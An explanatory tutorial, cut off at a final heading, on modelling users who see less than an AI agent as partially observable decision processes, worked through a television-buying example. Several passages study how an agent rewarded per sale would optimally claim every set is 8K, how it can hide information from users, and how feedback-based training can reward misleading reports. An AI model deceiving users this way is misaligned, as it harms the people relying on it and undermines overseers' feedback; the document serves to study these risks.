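# Modelling a user who sees less than the agent as a partially observable decision process

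## The situation being modelled and the mathematics it needs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of someone who has to act, step by step, in a world they see only in part. The model has a true state, which determines what happens next and how good an outcome is; observations, which give clues to the true state; and a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes as observations arrive. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to work by Drake in 1962 and Åström in 1965. His example is a physician who must choose between waiting, ordering more tests and operating, without knowing for certain which disease the patient has.

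AI systems have made another case common, in which a person (the user) asks a system (the agent) for advice because the agent can see something the user cannot. The user then has to judge the reply or act on it.

### A television the user cannot inspect

Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the agent can read the table of specifications. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a marketplace with cases like this, where customers must get product information from a chatbot. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase fails the requirement scores −1. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the lowest price at which the customer could have met it, divided by the price paid, so the maximum score is 1.

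A simpler reward is enough for most purposes. The user gets +1 for buying an 8K set, −1 for buying any other set and 0 for leaving. Suppose the user starts with a belief of 0.3 (an invented number) that the set in front of them is 8K. If b is that belief, the expected value of buying is b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1. At 0.3 this is −0.4, which is worse than leaving. The user should buy only when b is above 0.5. The price rule of Liang and colleagues would change that threshold. If the user pays $1,500 when another 8K set costs $1,000, a right purchase earns only two thirds of a point, so b must be above 0.6.

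A user who could read the table would buy in the 30% of cases where the set is 8K and leave in the rest, for an average of 0.3. Without the table, the best available average is 0. So the agent's view of the table is worth up to 0.3 to this user, if the agent reports it accurately and the user believes the report. If the agent always claims 8K and the user always believes it, the average falls to −0.4.

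### The parts of the model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the simpler model on which the POMDP builds, the decision-maker always knows the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it means that the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

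A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this gives the same expected total as a process without discounting that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. This interpretation suits a conversation that the user may abandon at any turn. The discounted sum of rewards over one sequence of events is its return, G.

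A POMDP extends an MDP to the case where the decision-maker cannot observe the state directly. It adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation kernel, O, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

| Part | In the television example |
|---|---|
| States, S | The set is 8K, or it is not |
| Actions, A | Ask the agent, examine the set, buy, leave |
| Transitions, T | Asking and examining leave the resolution as it was; buying or leaving ends the episode |
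| Observations, Ω | A price tag, a picture on the screen, a reply from the agent |
| Observation kernel, O | How often an 8K set, and how often any other set, goes with each price, picture or reply |
| Reward, R | +1 for a right purchase, −1 for a wrong one, 0 otherwise |
| Discount factor, γ | Close to 1, since the episode lasts a few turns |

A starting belief, here 0.3, completes the description. Papers differ in notation and some details. Kaelbling and colleagues let an observation depend on both the last action and the state it led to, while *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it depend on the state alone. A modeller who prefers the second, shorter form can add the last action to the state.

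The table describes the user's problem. The agent observes the same true state through a different observation kernel, and all the difficulty comes from this difference. Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case, where the agent sees the full state and the human sees only observations of it. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, the agent's view also has gaps, because some entries in the specification table are marked "not specified".

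A POMDP treats actions that gather information like any other actions. Asking a question takes time, and its benefit comes from the observation it produces. The standard example is the tiger game. In the version given in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The player can listen for a growl at a penalty of 1, with a 15% chance of hearing it from the wrong side. With one move left, the player should open a door only if they are more than 90% sure where the tiger is. The television buyer needs to be only 50% sure, because a wrong purchase loses no more than a right one gains.

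### Updating a belief

After taking action a and receiving observation o, the decision-maker replaces the old belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on giving language models an explicit belief, splits the calculation into prediction and correction. The sum over s is the prediction. It applies the transition function to the old belief to give the probability of each new state before the observation comes in. Multiplying by O is the correction, which gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely and less to the others. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

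The television buyer could use a phone app that examines the screen and, like the tiger player's hearing, is wrong 15% of the time, whether or not the set is 8K. Examining a set does not alter it, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.3. If the app reports "8K", the correction step gives 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 for "8K" and 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 for "not 8K". Dividing 0.255 by their sum, 0.36, gives a new belief of about 0.71, so the user should buy. If the app reports "not 8K", the belief drops to about 0.07. Averaged over both reports, a user with the app has an expected reward of 0.15 per visit, half of what the specification table would provide.

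A second report of 8K would raise the belief from 0.71 to about 0.93 if the app's errors are independent between readings. If the app misjudges a particular panel every time, running it again gives the user no new information. To represent such an app, the modeller has to include its fault in the state.

The prediction step matters when the state of the world changes. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, with a goal in the third. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look alike. A command to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west, and a move that would take it past either end of the corridor leaves it where it is. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each cell other than the goal. It moves east and does not see the goal. Prediction gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells.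 Correction rules out the third, since the robot would have recognised it, and scaling up the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot now believes it is probably at the eastern end, although its two observations were the same.

### Why the belief can replace the history

The robot could not have worked this out from its last observation alone. In general, a good decision in a POMDP may depend on everything the decision-maker has done and seen, a record that grows with every step. The belief has one number per state, however long the history. It is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the decision-maker has it, the rest of the history contains no information that bears on the decision. Hauskrecht requires any such summary to give the same probabilities as the full history for the current state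 and for the next observation after any action. The belief meets both conditions in the standard model, and the update formula suggests why, since it uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation.

A buyer who has seen two contradictory reports from the app and a buyer who has seen none both have a belief of 0.3, so both should act in the same way from here on. If each buyer kept only the most probable state, "not 8K", a buyer at 0.3 would look the same as a buyer at 0.01, yet asking the agent a question may be worth the trouble at 0.3 and hardly worth it at 0.01. Hauskrecht notes that a belief over the current state is no longer enough in models where observations or actions arrive with a delay.

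Because the belief is a sufficient statistic, a POMDP can be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action in this belief MDP is the average of R(s, a) over the belief, which for buying is the 2b − 1 from above. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, as though the decision-maker earned reward for merely believing it was in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so believed and true reward agree on average. This is sound only if the model is correct. If a user misunderstands how observations are produced, their belief can be systematically biased, and an agent can then raise the reward the user expects without raising the reward the user gets.

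Finding the best policy is much harder than updating a belief. According to *Belief-State Engine*, exact solution is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory) when the number of steps is finite, and undecidable when it is infinite. Even storing the belief can be impractical. Liang and colleagues describe each television by eight features with three possible entries each, or 6,561 combinations, and offer the customer three televisions at a time. A full belief over all three would need about 282 billion probabilities. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization*, describe the usual remedy of keeping a separate small belief for each feature. They join features only when some information links them, as price and resolution would be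 linked for a user who thinks that 8K sets cost more.

### What the user cannot see and what the agent cannot see

Dialogue researchers used POMDPs well before today's chatbots, with the machine as the decision-maker. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, explains that they did so because speech recognisers make frequent errors that no one can reliably detect, so a telephone system is never certain where the conversation stands. The true state in these models mostly describes the user. In *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013), for instance, it consists of the user's last utterance, the user's current intention and the context. Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013), in *Affect Control Processes*, extended the approach to feelings and social identity, with a tutoring program and a device that helps people with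 Alzheimer's disease wash their hands. A shop assistant modelled this way would be uncertain whether the customer had said 8K or 4K, or how much the customer cared about price.

The television buyer has a different problem. The agent may have understood the request perfectly, but the user lacks a fact about the world. The work of Chitnis and colleagues is closer to this case, except that the robot lacks the information and the human supplies it. A human tells a search-and-rescue robot that two victims are probably in the same room, and the robot treats the statement as another observation with a degree of confidence attached.

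Often both gaps exist at once. In the marketplace of Liang and colleagues, the customer cannot see the specifications, and the chatbot does not know the customer's preferences in advance. The chatbot also cannot see the customer's belief, so it does not know how the customer will act on a given reply. A single POMDP handles this badly because it has one decision-maker and, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi observe, has to treat everyone else as noise in the environment. Models with two players remove this limit. A single POMDP for the buyer treats the agent as a second phone app with a fixed error rate, even though the agent's replies depend on its training, much of which comes from the judgements of people in the buyer's position.

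### Modelling the user's choices and training on them

Using those judgements as data requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks better options more often but not always. When the options are two courses of events with returns G and G′, the person prefers the one worth G with probability

σ(β(G − G′)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices depend on value. At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows the person almost never picks the worse one. When the person is uncertain, expected values replace the returns. The television buyer at a belief of 0.3 compares −0.4 for buying with 0 for leaving, and would buy 40% of the time with β = 1, 12% with β = 5 and 2% with β = 10. Lang and colleagues state that the assumption is false of real people, but defend it as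 optimistic because they expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those that arise for a Boltzmann-rational human. That seems a fair defence for showing that something can go wrong, though it is weaker support for a claim that a remedy will work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in reverse, to infer values from choices. Liang and colleagues describe three steps. People first compare pairs of outputs, such as two conversations with a shopping assistant, and say which they prefer. A reward model then learns to score outputs so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent towards high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for this last step. Direct preference optimisation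 (DPO) instead trains the agent directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

In theory, there is good reason to expect the procedure to work when people see everything. Lang and colleagues restate a 2023 result by Skalse and others that, with unlimited comparisons from a Boltzmann-rational human who sees the full sequence of states, the choice probabilities determine the return of every sequence, up to a constant added to all of them. The sigmoid function σ can be inverted, so a known β turns each probability into a difference in return; at β = 1, a 73% preference means a difference of 1. The added constant does not affect which policy is best. The proof assumes that the evaluator compares what happened, but the television buyer, asked to rate the conversation before the set arrives, can compare only what the agent said.

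## Writing down who knows what

A fixed error rate is enough to model the television buyer's phone app, but not the agent, because the agent's replies may depend on what it has seen, what it expects the buyer to believe and what it gains from a sale. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) advises modellers to list the state variables first, then each side's actions and observations, then the rules by which the task and each side's internal state change, and finally the policies and rewards.

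### Choices that shape the model

For the television, the state must contain the resolution, and the price if the user cares about it. It must also contain the user's needs, which, unlike the resolution and price, the user knows and the agent does not. If a user stops trusting the agent after one false claim, the state must also record whether the agent has made one. Gori and colleagues point out that each such addition makes the model harder to solve.

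With two players, the observation kernel becomes a joint one, O(oᵁ, oᴬ | s′, aᵁ, aᴬ), where U is the user and A is the agent. It gives the probability of each pair of observations, since the user and the agent may see some of the same things, such as a price tag. The joint kernel also allows a precise definition of private information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent as having no private information if some function always maps the user's observation to the agent's. No such function exists when only the agent can open the specification table.

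The agent's action aᴬ appears in this kernel because an agent can change what the user sees without changing the world. For example, an agent laying out a product page can leave off a television's resolution without changing the television. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action, with the same effects on the state and the immediate reward, would give the user a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state. A full product page is more informative than a copy with the resolution blacked out, because anyone could make the copy from the full page but couldn't recover the resolution from the copy alone.

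A message is then an action that changes only the other side's observation. Emmons and colleagues add a message to the sender's action and a copy of it to the receiver's observation, with enough different messages for the sender to report everything it has observed. In real conversations the agent has to leave something out, which a model with unlimited messages cannot represent. For example, a full account of three televisions with eight features each would have 24 entries, and most customers would not read it.

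Which way information has to travel depends on who acts. Suppose half of all customers need an 8K set, while the other half get +1 for any purchase. As before, 30% of sets are 8K. If the customer buys the set, the agent only has to report the resolution. Customers who need 8K then average 0.3 and the others average 1, so the overall average is 0.65. If the agent places the order without knowing what the customer needs, the average drops to 0.3. An 8K set suits everyone, but any other set averages 0 because it pleases half the customers and disappoints the other half. The average returns to 0.65 if customers tell the agent what they need.

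Timing matters less, since a model with simultaneous moves can represent turn-taking by giving the waiting player an action that does nothing. Gori and colleagues prefer to model the turns explicitly. In each round, the user observes, updates an internal state and acts, and then the assistant does the same.

The last choice is whose reward counts. Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's reward. If both players receive that reward, the model is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). If their rewards can differ, it is a partially observable stochastic game. Gori and colleagues adopt the stochastic game partly because a well-meaning assistant might still reason differently from the user, for instance by giving more weight to the long term. The rewards differ more obviously when a shop pays its agent a commission.

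### The user's decision problem

The simplest way to write the television example is from the user's side, with the agent as a source of input. Liang and colleagues describe the user's POMDP by the tuple

⟨S, Aᵁ, Ωᵁ, T, Oᵁ, P₀, R, γ, θ⟩.

Most of these parts are standard, but restricted to the user's own actions and observations. P₀ is the probability of each starting state. θ stands for the user's preferences, which the reward function depends on and the agent does not know in advance.

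The user also carries an internal state, z, from step to step. It can be a belief, but Liang and colleagues also let it include things like mood or focus of attention. The user chooses each action with a probability that depends on z, and z changes after each new observation. The user talks to the agent up to time k, in what Liang and colleagues call the interaction phase. The acting phase follows and lasts long enough for the consequences to appear. Only rewards from the acting phase count, so a pleasant conversation adds no reward in itself.

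The states and the starting belief are the same as in the television example. Buying and leaving belong to the acting phase, and θ is the requirement for 8K. Suppose the conversation leaves the user with a belief of 0.9. The user expects a reward of 0.8 from buying, but gets −1 if the set is not 8K. Because this form clearly shows the gap between expected and actual reward, Liang and colleagues use it to argue for collecting feedback after the outcome is known.

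The form does not represent why the agent said what it said. In the acting phase, the conversation matters only through the value of z it produced, and the tuple does not include the agent's aims. Liang and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that the user and the AI share one model of how the world works and differ only in their beliefs about its state. If a customer misunderstands what the labels on televisions mean, the modeller has to express this as a mistaken belief about the state.

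### The agent's decision problem

To ask what an agent with a given aim would say, the modeller can make the agent the decision-maker and put the user's mind into the state. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, call this a communication POMDP. In their example, Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about features such as the number of bedrooms. Luca then decides whether to sign up for a showing. Sam's problem has the tuple

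⟨S × B × Π, M, T, R, Ω, O⟩.

Each state has three components: a state of the world from S, the listener's belief from B, and a speaker model from Π, which is the listener's assumption about how the speaker chooses messages. M is the set of messages, and R is the speaker's reward. The speaker's observations, Ω, are the listener's actions. In this model, the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward under their belief.

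The television example shows why the speaker model has to be in the state. Suppose a set is not 8K, the user's belief that it is 8K is 0.3, and the agent says "8K". If the user assumes that the agent says this about 95% of 8K sets and 5% of other sets, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.89, and the user buys. If the user instead assumes a sales pitch, in which the agent says "8K" about every 8K set and about 80% of the others, the belief rises only to 0.35, and the user leaves. The world, the starting belief and the message are the same in both cases, so the transition function cannot predict what the user will do without the speaker model.

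The agent sees only whether the user buys or leaves. A purchase shows that the user's belief was above 0.5, but not whether it was 0.6 or 0.9. The agent therefore needs a nested belief, which is a belief about the user's belief. Interactive POMDPs, the framework of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, extend the nesting to what the user thinks the agent believes, and so on. The tuple as written lists no observations of the world, although Sam can see the house. A modeller whose agent has an incomplete specification table would need to add the table's entries to Ω.

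The agent can have any reward in this form. If the agent earns 1 for each sale and customers hold the trusting speaker model, the best policy in a single visit is to call every set 8K. Every customer then buys and loses 0.4 on average. If the agent earns the customer's reward instead, and the rest of the tuple stays the same, the best policy is to report the resolution correctly.

This formulation requires a fixed rule for how the user updates their beliefs and acts. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a speaker might assume a simple, unsuspecting listener, and argue that this assumption can support reasonable inferences even when it is wrong. It seems less safe over many visits, since a customer who keeps receiving the wrong television will probably stop relying on what the agent says.

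### A game with two players

A partially observable assistance game treats both sides as decision-makers. Emmons and colleagues define it by the tuple

⟨S, {Aᵁ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᵁ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩.

The next state depends on both players' actions. O is the joint observation kernel, and Θ is the set of possible preferences. The true preference, θ, stays fixed, and only the user observes it. Both players receive the same reward, R, which depends on θ, so the agent has to work out what to maximise.

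For the television, S again contains "8K" and "not 8K", and Θ contains "needs 8K" and "happy with any set". The user can state a need, ask a question, buy or leave, and the agent can send a message. The user observes the price tag and the agent's messages, while the agent observes the specification table and the user's messages. Each player has a policy that maps everything they have seen and done to their next action. The tuple does not include beliefs, which follow from the game and the two policies.

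A solution to the game is a pair of policies, and several pairs may be equally good. If "8K" means that the set is 8K, and a user who needs 8K buys on hearing it, that user averages 0.3. The average is also 0.3 if both sides agree to use the words the other way round. But if the agent follows the ordinary convention and the user follows the reversed one, the user buys only the wrong sets and averages −0.7. We can't tell from an optimal pair which convention real customers follow. Emmons and colleagues therefore also study agents that face a fixed user policy, such as that of a user who takes what they see at face value, and call the agent's best policy against it a best response.

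| | User's own POMDP | Agent's POMDP | Two-player assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Liang and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues | Emmons and colleagues |
| Assumes | Conversation first, action afterwards; one shared model of how the world works | A fixed rule for how the user updates beliefs and acts | One shared reward, which only the user knows at the start |
| Can express | The gap between what the user expects and what the user gets | An agent with its own aims that plans around the user's belief and trust | Private information on both sides, and two players who fit their policies to each other |
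| Leaves out | The agent's reasons for its messages | A user who changes strategy in response to the agent's policy | An agent whose interests conflict with the user's |
| Cost of an exact solution | PSPACE-hard in general, though easy for one television | That of a POMDP whose states include probability distributions, so even two world states give infinitely many states | NEXP-hard in general |

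The user's POMDP is enough to check whether customers end up with what they expected. Studying sales incentives requires the agent's POMDP, or a stochastic game if customers learn to resist the pitch. The assistance game is the natural choice for working out what an ideal helper would do.

### What the complexity results mean in practice

Even a restricted version of the agent's problem is hard in the worst case. In a hidden-goal Markov decision process, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) introduced in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, the assistant sees the whole state of the world and everything the user does. Only the user's goal is hidden. The tuple is

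⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩,

where G is the set of possible goals, A and A′ are the actions of the user and the assistant, π is the user's policy, and I_S and I_G give the probabilities of the starting state and the goal. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP.

Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. In the worst case, hiding only the goal makes the problem as hard as it is for a general POMDP. The result holds even when every action has a predictable effect, because the user's behaviour can still be random. For ordinary POMDPs, predictable effects make the problem NP-complete, which is probably easier.

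The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula made of several clauses, and the user's hidden goal is to make one of them true. The user and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false. The user chooses at random, and the assistant receives a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true at the end. The assistant can guarantee this reward only if it can make every clause true whatever the user does, and deciding whether it can is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

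Fern and colleagues call the cases in this proof "quite pathological", because the user's actions give almost no evidence about the goal until it is too late to use it. A real customer will usually answer a question about what they need. They therefore also study a narrower model, in which the user is competent without help, accepts help when it is useful and loses nothing when it is not. In this model, a simple rule that does not plan ahead does almost as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is. Doubling the number of equally likely goals raises this limit by only a fixed amount.

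Games with two players are harder still. Emmons and colleagues note that their game is computationally equivalent to a two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check. No exact method can solve all such games in time polynomial in the size of the game. The same is widely believed, but not proved, for PSPACE-complete problems.

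The problem is hard because the number of possible policy pairs grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each player has three actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over three steps, a deterministic policy must specify an action for seven different histories, which gives 2,187 policies per player and about 4.8 million pairs. Over five steps there are about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs. A search has to consider the policies in pairs because the value of "buy when the agent says 8K" depends on when the agent says it.

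Modellers often write down the two-player model and then fix one or both policies. Gori and colleagues describe the resulting cases. If both policies are fixed, there is nothing left to optimise, and the model serves as a simulator for testing a design. If only the user's policy is fixed, designing the assistant becomes a single-agent MDP or POMDP. If only the assistant's policy is fixed, predicting the user becomes the single-agent problem. The problem remains a full two-player game only when both the user and the assistant have to learn.

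Treating the user's policy as fixed causes problems if real users adapt. Standard learning methods assume that the same action in the same state always leads to each result with the same probability. This assumption fails if customers become more sceptical while the agent is learning, and Gori and colleagues warn that the agent may then never settle on a good policy. They also describe a problem with assigning credit, since an agent may look successful because its users have learned to work around its mistakes.

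### A telephone fault as a Dec-POMDP

In telephone support, both sides hold information and both have to act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that models such conversations as a Dec-POMDP. The AI agent under test talks to a simulated customer played by another language model. In the telecom part, the agent has 13 software tools for the company's records and the customer has 30 for a simulated phone.

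The state has two main parts, the world and the history of the interaction. The world consists of the agent's database, which holds customers, lines and plans, and the user's database, which holds the condition of the phone. Each player can directly access only their own database. On each turn, a player either uses a tool and sees the result, or sends a message that the other player sees. One player's action can still affect the other's database. For example, if the agent enables roaming in the company's records, the user's phone can roam.

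In one task, a phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The setup program has switched on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card, but the agent knows neither fact. In the sample conversation from Barres and colleagues, the agent finds that the account is active and asks the customer to check airplane mode and the signal. The customer's tool shows that airplane mode is on, that there is no signal, and that the SIM card is invalid. The customer passes on the first two facts but does not mention the SIM card. Switching off airplane mode does not fix the phone, so the agent has to ask about the card. Once the customer reseats it, the signal returns. The simulated customer has instructions to disclose information gradually, so the omission is partly by design, though real callers do the same.

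The reward for a telecom task depends on the phone's final state, not on whether the customer is pleased. In this task, the agent succeeds if the phone's service status is "connected".

Barres and colleagues measured the effect of divided control by comparing the default condition, in which the agent has to guide the customer, with one in which the agent receives a written summary of the problem and operates all the tools itself. Success on a single attempt was 18 percentage points lower in the default condition for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 25 points lower for its o4-mini. The agent working alone also sees the phone's full readings and the criteria for success, so the drop reflects the difficulty of getting information from the customer as well as the difficulty of giving instructions.

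Errors by the simulated customer can explain only part of it. Annotators read 50 telecom conversations and found simulator errors in 16%, and errors that prevented the agent from solving the task in only 6%. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the customer has no tools, the figures were 40% and 12%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rates to the phone tools, which limit what the simulated customer can do or claim.

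In those first results, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Newer models solve nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among 30 models on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard in May 2026, with 99.3%. By June 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 had both scored 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. A model that scores 99% while guiding a customer could gain at most one percentage point from controlling everything itself, so the measured penalty on these tasks has almost disappeared for the best models.

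This is good evidence that current agents can handle split information when the other side is cooperative and follows instructions one at a time. It is weaker evidence about people. Barres and colleagues say that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, which requires the expert to work out how the customer understands the problem. The simulated customer also wants the same result as the agent, so the scores are little evidence about agents with a reason to mislead.

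### Common modelling errors

A common error is to omit something the user cares about from the state. If the state in the television example records only the resolution, an 8K set at $1,500 and another at $1,000 both earn +1, and an agent trained in this model gets no extra reward for mentioning the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues avoid this with their price rule, and they also vary whether the user can see the price and whether the user prioritizes a low price. In another telecom task, the customer will accept only an excellent connection speed and refuses to change plan. If the state recorded only whether the phone was connected, a slow connection would count as a success.

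Another error is to treat the agent's report as a sensor reading. Suppose the user models the agent as a phone app that is wrong 15% of the time, but the agent says "8K" about every set. Each claim then raises the user's belief to 0.71, so the user expects to gain about 0.42 from each purchase but loses 0.4 on average. Asking again makes things worse, because the user counts the repeated claim as new evidence.

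Emmons and colleagues show that a user who knows the game and the agent's policy can avoid this, because she can calculate correct probabilities for the state of the world even if the agent interferes with observations. The user in the example would ignore the claim, stay at 0.3 and leave. If training changes the agent between visits, the user also needs to know the agent's initial policy and how training changes it. A well-calibrated prior over possible policies is enough, but customers of a new shopping assistant have little to base one on. A modeller who uses a fixed error rate assumes that this problem has already been solved.

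Modellers also tend to assume that the agent sees everything. This assumption is useful for studying the user's ignorance in isolation, as Lang and colleagues do, but it is rarely true of deployed systems. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models a tool-using agent as a POMDP of its own. The agent cannot see the user's intention, how its software tools really work or whether the services behind them are running. It sees only the request, the tools' names and descriptions, and their output. In tests on 21 models, most of them small by current standards, misleading information about tools lowered accuracy by roughly 40%, and a temporary failure of the first tool call lowered it by roughly 30%. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

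The assumption also affects how a modeller interprets a false statement. A false claim of 8K contradicts what the agent knows if it has seen the resolution, but is a guess if the table's entry is blank. Suppose the entry is blank for one set in five, whatever the resolution. An honest agent then has nothing to report for those sets, so the user leaves, and the agent's help is worth 0.24 per visit instead of 0.3. Completing the table would recover that 0.06, but training the agent to be more honest would not.

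## Updating the user's belief from observations and messages

A television buyer can apply Bayes' rule whether they hear "8K" from the phone app or from the agent. The rule requires the probability of hearing "8K" about each kind of television. A tester can measure this probability once for the app, but for the agent it depends on a policy the buyer cannot observe, so the buyer has to rely on a speaker model.

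If P̂(m | s) is the probability that the user assumes for message m in state s, the update is

b′(s) ∝ P̂(m | s) × b(s).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the user has to rescale the products to add up to 1. This belief covers only the present state, but someone judging a finished conversation needs a belief over whole sequences of states.

### One wrong number in the speaker model

Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 0.3 that the set is 8K and assumes that the agent says "8K" for 95% of 8K sets and 20% of other sets. When the agent says "8K", the two products are 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Dividing 0.285 by their sum gives a belief of 0.67. The buyer expects to gain 0.34 and buys.

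Suppose the agent actually says "8K" for 80% of other sets. The second product should then have been 0.56, which makes the correct belief 0.34, and each purchase loses 0.33 on average. The buyer did the arithmetic correctly, and the whole loss comes from using the wrong value for this rate in the speaker model.

A rough estimate of that number would have been enough for the buyer. The message "8K" multiplies the buyer's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 4.75 in the buyer's model and 1.19 in reality. Starting from odds of 3 to 7, the buyer purchases if the ratio is above 2.33, so any assumed false-claim rate above about 41% would have prevented the purchase.

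Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari point out in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (2019) that silence can be informative too. In the buyer's model, the agent omits "8K" when describing 5% of 8K sets and 80% of other sets, so if it describes a set without mentioning 8K, the buyer's belief that the set is 8K should fall to 0.03.

### Accuracy, belief and sincerity

The buyer's 20% covers both the possibility that the specification table is wrong and the possibility that the agent read it correctly but said something else. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, separates these possibilities with a communicative interactive POMDP, which adds messages to the interactive POMDP. In his example, a friend named Joe says that it is 45°F in Palo Alto. Joe's weather app may be set to Chicago, or Joe may be a prankster.

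The listener keeps a joint belief over the world and the speaker. If μ is the listener's model of the speaker, including the speaker's beliefs and aims, and μ′ is that model after the speaker has observed o, a simplified form of the update is

p(s, μ′ | m) ∝ p(m | μ′) × p(μ′ | o, μ) × p(o | s, μ) × p(s, μ).

The factors, from right to left, are the listener's prior belief, the accuracy of the speaker's senses, the way the speaker's belief responds to the observation, and the speaker's sincerity, which links that belief to the message. The listener does not see the observation o, so the full update sums over everything the speaker might have observed.

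Separating errors in the table from errors in the agent's report matters when the user can check the table. Suppose the agent always repeats the table, and the table says "8K" for 95% of 8K sets and 20% of others. Reading the table after hearing the agent would leave the user's belief at 0.67. If instead the table is perfect and the agent sometimes misreports it, the user can read the table to find out for certain whether the set is 8K. The agent's message has the same probabilities in both cases, so the user cannot use the simple speaker model to decide whether checking is worthwhile.

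Gmytrasiewicz derives a speaker's sincerity from its motives. The speaker chooses messages by the Boltzmann rule, so it is more likely to send those that serve its interests. Suppose the agent expects the user to buy after hearing "8K" and to leave otherwise. An agent that shares the user's reward gains 1 by saying "8K" about an 8K set and loses 1 by saying it about any other set. With β = 3, it says "8K" about 95% of 8K sets and 5% of others. An agent that earns 1 per sale gains 1 whichever set it says this about. It therefore says "8K" 95% of the time whatever the resolution, so the user's belief should stay at 0.3.

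In the paper's tiger game, two players share a reward and hear growls that are only 60% accurate. One player has heard two growls from the left and believes with probability 0.69 that the tiger is there. The partner then reports a belief of 0.6. A sincere partner who says 0.6 must have heard one growl from the left, so the player should treat the report as a third growl and raise its belief to 0.77. Averaging the two numbers would instead make the player less sure. If the growls keep coming from the left, continuing to exchange beliefs lets the player reach 0.94 at the fifth step instead of the eighth.

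The partner's next report, 0.77, already includes two growls that the player has counted, one heard by each of them. A player who treated the report as entirely new evidence would jump to 0.94, when the correct belief is 0.88. The full update avoids this double counting because it tracks the reasons for the partner's belief. A television buyer could make the same mistake by telling the agent that the picture looks sharp, then counting it as new evidence when the agent later cites the sharp picture as a reason to think the set is 8K.

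In this framework, no player can model another as more sophisticated than themselves. Gmytrasiewicz leaves a detailed study of deception to future work, but suggests that listeners can protect themselves by out-thinking the speaker. A user may not be able to do this if the agent is better at predicting people than the user is at predicting agents.

### A listener who counts

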